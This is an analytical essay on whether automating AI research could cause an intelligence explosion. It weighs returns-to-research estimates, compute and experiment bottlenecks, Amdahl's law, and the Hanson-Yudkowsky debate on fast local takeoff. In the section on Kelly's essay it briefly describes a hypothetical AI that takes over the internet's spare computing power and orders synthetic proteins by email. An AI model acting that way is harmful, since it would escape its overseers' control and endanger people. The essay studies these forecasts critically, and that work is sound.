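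So the choice of input can put r above or below 1. If academic researchers contribute much to progress at the companies, the second method overstates how fast effort has grown, because academia has probably grown more slowly. In that case, r is higher than 0.96. But if most outside ideas fail at the scale of the largest models, the company's own inputs are the better measure. Both methods also use data from a period when computing power was growing. Ho and Whitfill calculate that with computing power fixed, all their estimates would shrink to about a third, and none would reach 1.

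### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) worked out what would happen if the higher estimates were right and AI systems did all AI research. The 22 authors include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Eric Horvitz, who co-chaired the AAAI panel that in 2009 reported skepticism about an intelligence explosion.

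They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields. On these averages, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 2.6, while doubling software quality roughly halves the rate of further progress for the same number of researchers. They assume that under full automation, doubling software quality also doubles the effective number of AI researchers. Together, these effects make progress 1.31 times as fast after each doubling of software quality, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before.

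| Doubling of software quality | Time it takes | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 7.9 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 10.5 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 17 months |

After nine doublings, or about a year and a half, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Chan and colleagues note that this result requires r to stay at its estimated level and no other bottleneck to appear. They expect r to fall below 1 eventually because computation has physical limits.

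One of the averages, a 2.6-fold increase in pace from doubling the number of researchers, looks odd. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number would normally less than double the pace. If it exactly doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17, which doesn't change the conclusion. The calculation also assumes that progress is no faster than today when full automation begins, although Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. Such a sudden increase in researchers could make the acceleration much quicker.

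The conclusion is far more sensitive to r. If r is 1.07 and software gets harder to improve at the rate Chan and colleagues assume, progress still accelerates, but it takes about seven years and 47 doublings to become ten times faster. Those doublings would make the software more than a hundred trillion times better, and it would very probably reach a physical limit first. An r barely above 1 would therefore meet the formal condition for acceleration without compressing years of progress into months.

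### A newer estimate close to the threshold

The value 1.07 comes from the newest estimate, by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, dated 27 October 2026. The paper separates efficiency, the research output that AI gets from a unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Most earlier models combined these two kinds of progress.

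With fixed computing power and a fixed human staff, progress accelerates only if AI efficiency and capability both improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks very quickly and then has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more tasks, and the AI workforce doesn't grow. In the model, more copies of an AI don't help with tasks that none of them can do. On tasks the AI can do, many mediocre researchers can still replace an excellent one, as they could in earlier models for research as a whole.

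To estimate efficiency gains, Tadepalli combined four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed task has fallen, which gave a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year, so the return is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The paper also lists returns for other software, including 0.83 for computer chess, from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues.

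This estimate also depends on what counts as effort. Tadepalli counts only staff, but also gives a broader growth rate that includes computing power for experiments. Using that rate would lower the central return to 0.8.

To measure capability, Tadepalli started from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 percent success rate. The horizon doubled about every 131 days after 2023. A longer horizon automates more of the remaining work if most research time goes into short tasks than if most goes into long ones. Tadepalli estimated the mix of task lengths from METR's test tasks and concluded that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

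This gives a capability return of 3.45, far above the threshold, but the evidence for it is weak. The estimate of the mix relies on the 15 test tasks that take people more than four hours. Including all tasks over an hour cuts the return to about 1.4. The interval, 0.60 to 8.22, also extends below 1.

When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of the draws. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounted for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome. Acceleration never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurred in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

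### How strong the loop is now

Full automation is still hypothetical. Cunningham and colleagues asked how strong the loop is while people do much of the research. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration when the product of three terms is greater than 1.

1. **Return to research.** This is r for algorithmic efficiency. They take it to be about 1, because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year.
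2. **Response of research effort to capability.** This is the percentage by which effective research effort rises when AI models gain one point on Epoch's index. It is the least certain term.
3. **Response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.** They put this at about 6.5, assuming that better algorithms raise the index as much as an equal percentage increase in training compute.

With the first term at 1 and the third at 6.5, the second has to exceed about 0.15, which means each index point must raise research effort by more than about 15 percent. Suppose a company's AI gains one point and this raises research effort by 15 percent. Algorithmic efficiency then also rises by about 15 percent, which is enough to add about one more index point. If research effort rises by less than 15 percent, each point produces only part of another.

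For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of the period. In a more recent survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, well below the threshold.

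This is the best available estimate of the loop's present strength, but it is rough. In their note for METR, two of its nine authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a randomized METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. The survey also asked about staff productivity, but research effort includes computing power for experiments too. If staff account for a third of the effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises the total by only about 3 percent per point.

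The 9 percent figure could also be too low, because it is an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 19 percent a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to keep growing, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

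A loop below the threshold still adds to progress. At 9 percent, each index point leads to a little under 0.6 of another, which leads to a smaller fraction in turn. In the long run, this would more than double the progress that comes from new staff and computers, but growth would slow again if the company stopped adding them.

### Changing the return to research

The return of 1 in this calculation is lower than Ho and Whitfill's 1.2 to 1.9. Both estimate the same quantity and measure output as training efficiency, but Cunningham and colleagues measure effort by the companies' staff and computing power, while the higher values come from counts of papers. The like-for-like comparison is therefore with the 0.96 derived from OpenAI's inputs, which is almost the same as 1. This agreement is weak support, because Parker Whitfill worked on both studies and they rely on similar data.

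Still, paper counts might be the better measure of effort, so it is worth seeing what the higher values would do to the threshold.

| Return to research | What the effort measure counts | Threshold for each index point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 16% |
| 1.0 | Staff and computing power at leading companies | 15% |
| 1.2 | Papers, lowest central estimate | 13% |
| 1.9 | Papers, highest central estimate | 8% |

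The estimated 9 percent is enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration only if the return is at least about 1.8. It is too low at a return of 1.2 but just high enough at 1.9, in which case this would already be happening.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. An estimate based on papers treats the whole research field as the source of progress, so the second term should measure how much AI helps the whole field, including academics who may use it less than Anthropic's staff. Using one company's self-reported gain instead probably overstates the loop's strength. The row mainly shows that present data can't rule out a loop above the threshold, even though the central estimate is below it.

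Uncertainty about algorithmic progress has just as large an effect. Estimates of its annual growth in the studies that Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, partly because some studies cover only the first stage of training and others cover the whole process. If research effort triples each year, 2.5-fold growth implies a return of 0.83 and a threshold of 18 percent, while tenfold growth implies a return of 2.1 and a threshold of 7 percent. Whether the loop is above the threshold therefore depends on which study is right.

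A loop above the threshold might later fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe temporary "growth spurts", which occur when AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, total efficiency would only double. AI seems most likely to help with work that can be tested quickly, such as making existing models run faster, and least likely to help with new model designs. Early gains could therefore overstate later ones.

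### What the laboratories report

Companies have better data than outsiders, but the figures they publish rarely match any term in the equations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic divided the company's model research and development into 378 kinds of task. They weighted each by the staff time it took and rated how far AI had automated it. The share of this work that Claude carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 percent in early 2026 to 26 percent in August.

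The rise is very fast, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has not published the task list. The index also measures automation rather than speed. If the automated 26 percent took no staff time and the rest took as long as before, the same staff could do 1.35 times as much work, far less than the fourfold gain in the staff survey. Help with the other 74 percent could explain some of the difference, and overestimation probably explains some too.

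Anthropic's other figures also show increases. Its staff merged about eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research output, because an AI can write long programs for unimportant work. A more relevant test compared the research decisions of Claude models with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for models from 2025. Choosing what to do next is part of the judgment that Lambert expected automated research to lack, so this result is modest evidence against his view.

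OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, but OpenAI did not give the starting figure. The increase suggests that the company finds the agents worth the computing power, since it could use the same computers to run experiments. It also means that research effort has recently grown faster than the threefold rate in the calibration. If growth in algorithmic efficiency doesn't speed up to match, the return to research is now below 1.

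OpenAI's results on research tasks are less impressive. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced people can complete, though they may need hours or days. In September 2026 Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks at OpenAI lasting four to eight hours. This fits Lambert's point that agents need people to direct them.

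Naam returned to the dispute that month in an essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, twelve years after his posts on the square law. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as showing that newer models had not clearly improved. This is a fair challenge to anyone who infers faster research from coding benchmarks. But flat scores on one company's hardest tasks are weak evidence that returns to research have fallen, because a test doesn't detect improvements too small to turn a failure into a success.

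In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose at about 16 points a year. Anthropic has likewise found no sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Progress has so far been roughly steady, even as automation grew and AI companies added staff and computing power very quickly. One would expect this if improvements were getting harder to find about as fast as research effort grew.

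This evidence does not yet count heavily against a later acceleration. Companies need months to turn research into a released model, so much of GPT-6 Astra's performance comes from work done when Anthropic's index, the only such measure available, was still close to 1 percent. A direct test would compare research teams that companies assign at random to successive models. Cunningham and colleagues propose such a trial because it would measure the least certain of their three terms.

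## Experiments, hardware and elapsed time as limits

Estimates of r based on company data combine staff and computing power into a single measure of research effort, but automation would increase staff far more than computing power. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would have no more chips for experiments than before, and a month-long experiment would still take a month.

### Kelly's essay and the replies to it

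In *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, criticized the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he called "thinkism". He was answering a scenario in which a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's unused computing power, works out within hours how to design artificial proteins, orders some from laboratories by email and has working nanotechnology a few days later. Kelly thought that "not much" would happen on the day after such an AI appeared.

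One of Kelly's examples was aging. Nobody can discover how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to run experiments on living cells, which take days, months or years. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but researchers have to check the simulation against real cells, which still age at their normal speed. He accepted that AI would speed up science and denied only that discoveries would be instant.

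His other examples included cancer, nuclear fusion and particle physics. None of them is AI research, so the essay's argument applies mainly to what a very capable AI could quickly do in the world. It applies to self-improvement only if improving AI also depends on slow experiments.

Supporters of the prediction had two replies. One was that a better mind needs fewer experiments. In *That Alien Message*, a story from May 2008, Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam pointed at a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. It might, but three frames could not show that the hypothesis was correct. For a falling apple, the predictions of Einstein's and Newton's theories differ by about one part in a billion, far less than a webcam can detect. No mind, however intelligent, can choose between theories that predict the same observations,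 although a better mind might more quickly find an experiment that separates them.

The other reply was that software needs no cells or particle colliders, so an AI can test changes to itself at the speed of a computer. This argument works well for changes such as a faster matrix operation or a better coding tool. But to find out whether a new training method produces better models, developers have to train models with it, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Kelly's objection therefore still applies to much of AI research, though the limits are chips and training time rather than living cells.

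Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, updates Kelly's argument. He accepts that AI research may soon be automated but doubts that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. In his view, models get good at what they can practice, and the data needed to practice most jobs does not exist. The internet contains a huge amount of code, but for most other work it has descriptions and advice rather than records of people doing the job. Reed compares this to learning chess from commentary instead of games. He argues that simulations would not solve this, because AI researchers confined to a data center couldn't tell whether better simulated results meant better real ones. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

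This is a good reason to expect slower progress in work that depends on customers, voters or physical equipment. It is a weaker objection to recursive self-improvement, because AI research supplies its own practice problems. If Reed is right, AI could get much better at AI research before it got much better at running a company.

### Intel as a test case

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), Naam gave an existing example of self-improvement that had not run away. He described large companies as entities with far more than human intelligence, some of which were already working to increase it. Intel used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then ran the software that helped design the next ones. This loop helped keep Moore's law going, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant.

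The example shows that a real feedback loop need not accelerate, even with a large, well-equipped team. But better chips added little to the workforce that designed them, whereas Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over a growing share of the research. They also point out that a company can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

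Naam added that the first smarter-than-human AI would not be smarter than everyone who had built it, including the tens or hundreds of thousands of people behind its hardware. This is plausible for a single AI, but a company could run many copies. Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on OpenAI's computers, which can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models used an average of about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to 20 million researchers, a figure that Chan and colleagues say could be off by a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that an AI with expert skills would cost no more to run than present models.

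A company with a workforce of that size would be limited by how many experiments it could run rather than by its number of researchers, especially since the AI researchers would also need chips to run.

### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl gave a rule in 1967 for how much a faster part can speed up a whole job. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work runs S times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, then

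speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/S)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 80 spent writing code and analyzing results and 20 spent waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding and analysis 50 times faster, they take 1.6 days. The whole project then takes 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times as fast. Even if the coding and analysis took no time, the 20 days of waiting would remain, so the project could never be more than 5 times as fast.

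| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share runs 50 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 14.5 | 20 |
| 99% | 33.6 | 100 |

If the share of the work that can be sped up rises from 95 to 99 percent, the highest possible overall speed-up rises from 20-fold to 100-fold. A forecast of very fast progress therefore depends on what happens to the tasks that are hardest to speed up.

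A speed-up of 4.6 would still fit a decade of progress into a little over two years, even though Amdahl's law is often used to dismiss an intelligence explosion. The law also treats the 20 days of waiting as fixed. Those who reply that a better mind needs fewer experiments are claiming that this waiting time can shrink. If the AI chose its experiments well enough to need only half as many, the project would take 11.6 days and the speed-up would be 8.6.

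In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones models the effect of AI on a field as depending on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law covers the first two factors and assumes the strongest possible bottlenecks, meaning that extra work on one task never makes up for missing work on another. For AI research, the main question is how far extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

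### Whether researchers can replace computing power

The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly companies change their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes. Suppose researchers' wages rise by one percent relative to the price of computing power. If companies respond by using two percent more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 2. If they don't change the mix at all, the elasticity is 0, and each researcher needs a fixed amount of computing power to be useful.

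The number makes a very large difference once AI researchers are plentiful. The table shows how much total research effort would grow if labor multiplied while research compute (the computing power spent on experiments) stayed fixed. It assumes labor and compute count equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 100 times the labor | Effort with 10,000 times the labor |
|---|---|---|
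| 0 | No increase | No increase |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times | 3,200 times |

Below 1, effort reaches a ceiling however many researchers there are. Above 1 it has no ceiling, and whether progress accelerates depends on r.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to estimate this elasticity for leading AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of computing power from chip rental prices. They measured how computing power per employee changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

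The basic model gives an elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers of 2.58. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies used far more of it per employee, as they would if one could easily replace the other.

But companies may have bought more computing power because their experiments had to grow. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's biggest AI model, each experiment gets more expensive as models grow, even while computation gets cheaper. Whitfill and Wu's other model therefore counts how many of these large experiments a company can afford. It gives an elasticity of −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On this model, a million extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

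Better algorithms would not remove this limit. Chan and colleagues explain that they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training the largest model in the same proportion, so a company can run no more large experiments than before. In that case, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be possible only if each advance made the next so much easier that progress would keep accelerating even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

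### How much the two estimates can bear

Neither estimate is reliable enough to choose between these futures. The weakest part of the data is research compute, which companies do not publish. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of large experiments a company could run therefore never changes in their data, although it is one of the two inputs whose effects they want to measure. They acknowledge that, for this reason, the estimate near zero "could be badly wrong".

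Epoch AI, by contrast, estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to work other than the final training runs of released models. That is nine times as much compute as final training used, rather than a third as much. Part of the gap probably comes from definitions, since a large training run for a model that OpenAI never released could count as either research or training.

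An error in the ratio would affect the elasticity only if the ratio were wrong by a different factor in different years. Epoch's figure covers only one year, so it can't show whether this happened. But it shows that experiments and other preparatory work are a major cost, and that a shortage of chips for them would matter if AI researchers couldn't make up for it.

The higher estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power. With a different calculation, it falls from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. A value so close to 1 would still allow a lot of progress. If both inputs count equally at the start, the ceiling on research effort is about 325 times the starting level, compared with 2 times at an elasticity of 0.5.

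From 2014 to 2024, companies gave each researcher more and more computing power. Automation would leave each AI researcher with far less than any human researcher had. Even perfect data from that decade may therefore be a poor guide to how useful researchers are with so little computing power.

### Fewer and smaller experiments

AI researchers could get around a shortage of chips by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Some researchers saw it as an engineering problem that more scaling could solve, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth. Two said that AI would easily generate many ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. An AI with better judgment would use less compute on bad ideas.

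Some evidence suggests that AI can acquire such judgment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues trained a system to predict which of two research ideas would score better on a set of tests. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64 percent of the time, while human experts did no better than guessing. A team with this system would still have to run most of its experiments, but could run the more promising ones first.

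Smaller experiments could save much more, a possibility Whitfill and Wu include in their second model. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand times as many. A fixed saving like this raises the ceiling on progress but doesn't remove it. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to learn to draw conclusions from ever smaller experiments.

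Developers already make some predictions about large models from small ones. Before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI accurately predicted its final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But this prediction concerned one method at a larger size. Researchers more often need to know which of two methods will be better at full size, and the answer can change with scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which brings large gains at high levels of training compute and relatively small ones at low levels. Researchers who tested it only on small models would have underestimated it.

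### Work that has to happen in order

More chips would let a company run more experiments at once, but some experiments depend on the results of others. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that standard models of automated research overlook this. They assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there are already. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

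Trammell distinguishes two causes. First, experiments have "serial depth", meaning some computations have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips cannot shorten the wait. Second, researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and combine them, which overlaps with Lambert's point about similar copies. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

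He uses "parallelization technology" to mean anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the standard models still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

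Trammell doesn't claim to know which of these is true, and he still thinks automated research would probably produce a technological explosion. AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people, because they can share code and records without years of training. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. The results would show how large a group can get before adding agents stops helping, at least on small problems.

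Training a new model is probably the longest wait in AI research. Chan and colleagues report that it can take three months or more. At that pace, a company could produce at most four generations a year, however fast its researchers worked. Chan and colleagues also say that developers can get around this limit by repeatedly improving an existing model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to shorten the training itself.

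Developers would also have more reason to shorten training if research sped up. Suppose a company needs a model by a certain date and can train it on the same chips for either three months or one. The one-month run uses a third of the computing power but can start two months later, with newer methods. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, two months of research makes training only about 20 percent more efficient, so the three-month run produces a clearly better model. If research were six times as fast, those two months would triple efficiency and the two runs would produce equally good models. If it were faster still, the one-month run would be better. The three-month length is therefore partly a choice based on the current speed of research rather than a fixed delay. Nobody has good evidence on how short the runs could become.

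### Evidence that could decide between the two models

Data on how companies divide their research budgets could show whether labor can replace experiments. A company can now use the same chip to run either an experiment or an AI researcher. As AI labor gets cheaper, a company that can replace experiments with labor should spend a growing share of its budget on labor. If it cannot, the share going to experiments should grow, because the added researchers will need them. Labor here has to include human staff, so the hundredfold rise in the share of research compute that OpenAI gives its coding agents isn't enough to show that labor is replacing experiments. The agents may be doing work that people did before.

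Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues include the same breakdown among the figures they most want companies to publish.

Randomized trials would be more convincing than spending data, and Whitfill and Wu plan to run some to measure the elasticity. A trial could give some research teams ten times as many AI agents, some ten times as much research compute, some both and some neither. If the agents help a great deal without extra compute, they can replace experiments. If they help only when compute increases too, the estimate near zero is closer to the truth. The teams would have to work on methods for the largest models, because even a modest supply of chips allows plenty of tests on small problems.

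Companies could also retest improvements they have already adopted on models of many sizes, to find the smallest experiment that would have identified each one as an improvement. If the required size has grown as fast as the largest models, AI researchers will need a growing supply of chips. If it has stayed about the same, a shortage of research compute is a much weaker obstacle to acceleration.

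## The economists' view that improvement comes from whole economies

A company with enough chips for its experiments might speed up AI research enormously without leaving its rivals behind. Yudkowsky's fast local takeoff also requires one project to improve faster than the rest of the world combined. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher, made the fullest case against this. He argued that improvements come from many people and firms, who soon learn from one another's advances.

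In 2008 Hanson predicted that the world economy might one day double every few weeks, chiefly because of emulations, which are working computer copies of human brains. He objected only to the claim that the gains would stay inside one project. In a post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 10 percent. He thought they agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly.

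### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

People have always used tools to make better tools. Sometimes several tools help improve one another in a loop, and the whole set gets better quickly. Hanson observed that these bursts of improvement usually run out. By his count, no more than three in human history had made a large, lasting change to the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson asked his readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering a fictional company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that improve one another and plans to spend millions on improving them. It may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main advances secret and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It reveals itself only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even a tiny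 chance of success, and why anyone who doubted UberTool should believe the same story about a small AI project.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could make people better at solving problems, including the problem of improving computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen much of modern computing and had led a skilled team for years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson saw no sign that the team's tools had made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. He doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

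Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools could not improve the human brain, which performed most of the work. Suppose Engelbart expects better editing software to make writers 20 percent more productive, but he has overestimated tenfold how much of their effort goes into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain is then 2 percent, because the software doesn't improve their thinking. Even a large gain may come only once. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form a machine can run, might make itself 50 percent faster by processing its own code, but repeating the process with the faster version would bring no further improvement.

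His explanation also depended on how much larger the outside world is than any one company. If a company creates 1 percent of the technical progress it uses and gets the rest from outsiders, making its own staff 50 percent more productive raises its total progress by only half a percent. To produce as much progress as all outsiders combined, it would have to become 99 times as productive while they became no more productive.

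This explains Engelbart's failure well and makes his laboratory a poor precedent for a machine that can rewrite the system that does its thinking. But the argument about outside progress supports Hanson's view, because an AI project also depends on other people's chips, software and discoveries. Yudkowsky wrote that the outcome would differ if UberTool were a mind and could automate more and more of the intellectual work done outside the project. He did not show that one project could automate enough of that work before its rivals did.

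A system may also have access to its own code without knowing which changes to make. Hanson pointed out in June 2008 that the ability to change one's own design need not bring "the wisdom to usefully make such changes". Yudkowsky's distinction holds in that no company can rewrite its employees' brains, so AI has an opportunity that firms lack, but the size of that opportunity remains unknown.

The two also disagreed about how much computers had helped. Yudkowsky had suggested 10 percent, and Hanson asked whether he really thought a modern office worker was only 10 percent more productive than one with 1950s equipment. Yudkowsky answered that office work was irrelevant, because only gains that go into making better tools can compound. He was right to ask about those gains, but his 10 percent was a guess, which he had meant to be generous.

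### Architecture and content

Hanson's doubts about small projects came from his view that a mind's ability depends far more on its content (the many particular skills and facts it holds) than on its architecture (its general design). When he returned to the subject in 2014, after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he described intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks. A brain does these tasks by combining many specialized parts that evolution has refined, and software does them by combining parts from libraries that programmers have built up over decades. On this view, there is no single place to improve intelligence. An AI that was much better at innovation in general would need much better versions of thousands of parts, which he thought was too much work for a project the size of the Manhattan Project.

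Hanson illustrated this with a person in the year 1000 who has heard that something called industry is coming, involving iron and coal. The person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in a town square while everyone bows down. But industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in different places. Hanson thought that people who imagined one project inventing a superintelligence were making the same mistake.

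Hanson used Google as a modern comparison. In Open Philanthropy's notes of a conversation with him (2016), he said that better software had given the company a big advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. He expected intelligence to be similarly fragmented, so that a key insight in one area would not put an AI ahead in all the others.

His evidence that big insights are rare came partly from research on innovation. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that most innovation consists of many little things and that no academic field has lumpy progress when measured by citations. But citations are a doubtful measure here, because they count how often researchers mention a paper, which may differ greatly from how much the discovery improved what people can do.

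He also drew on his own years in AI, when he never saw one reasonable architecture do enormously better than another. Getting many details right mattered more. But those years ended in the early 1990s, and systems then had too little content and computing power to show what a better architecture would do with plenty of both.

In a live debate in 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Hanson wrote afterwards that the key issue was the size and power of the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking. If there were many such insights, each too hard for ordinary minds to use, a team that found one might use it to find the next before anyone else could.

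In 2008 he had considered a series of twenty such insights, each of which made a system twice as effective and so just able to find the next. Together they would make it about a million times as effective, which he thought was still far from enough. That seems too pessimistic, because a team of ten people is roughly a millionth of the world's researchers, and a millionfold gain would let it match all of them. More importantly, he objected that he had seen no evidence for a long series of powerful insights close together, and that in AI research he had mostly seen variations on a few old designs.

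Yudkowsky's main evidence for such insights was human evolution. He wrote an imaginary conversation, set before people had built much, about what the new hominids with language might achieve. In it, a skeptic argues that chimpanzees share 95 percent of the hominids' genome and will therefore be 95 percent as good at trading ideas. In reality, chimpanzees got no share in human technology, although nearly all the evolution that produced the human brain also produced theirs.

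Hanson read the same history differently, arguing that an improvement to the human brain could not spread to chimpanzees because genes do not pass between species. It spread only as humans did, while useful ideas also spread among humans by talk and imitation. In 2014 he added that human brains had differed from those of other primates just enough to let people pass on a great deal of culture.

The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a small change in design can have enormous consequences, but it is much weaker evidence that design can replace content. People had roughly modern brains for well over a hundred thousand years before they began to farm, and what they can do now depends on knowledge that billions of people have built up since. The change in the brain mattered so much because it let people accumulate content together.

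The example also doesn't show that another such threshold lies above the human level. In Yudkowsky's conversation, a believer offers several possible reasons why hominids left chimpanzees behind. Learning might compound during childhood, for example, or a brain might become powerful enough to control itself. But the believer doesn't choose among them, and without knowing which one is right, nobody can tell whether an AI would benefit from a similar jump.

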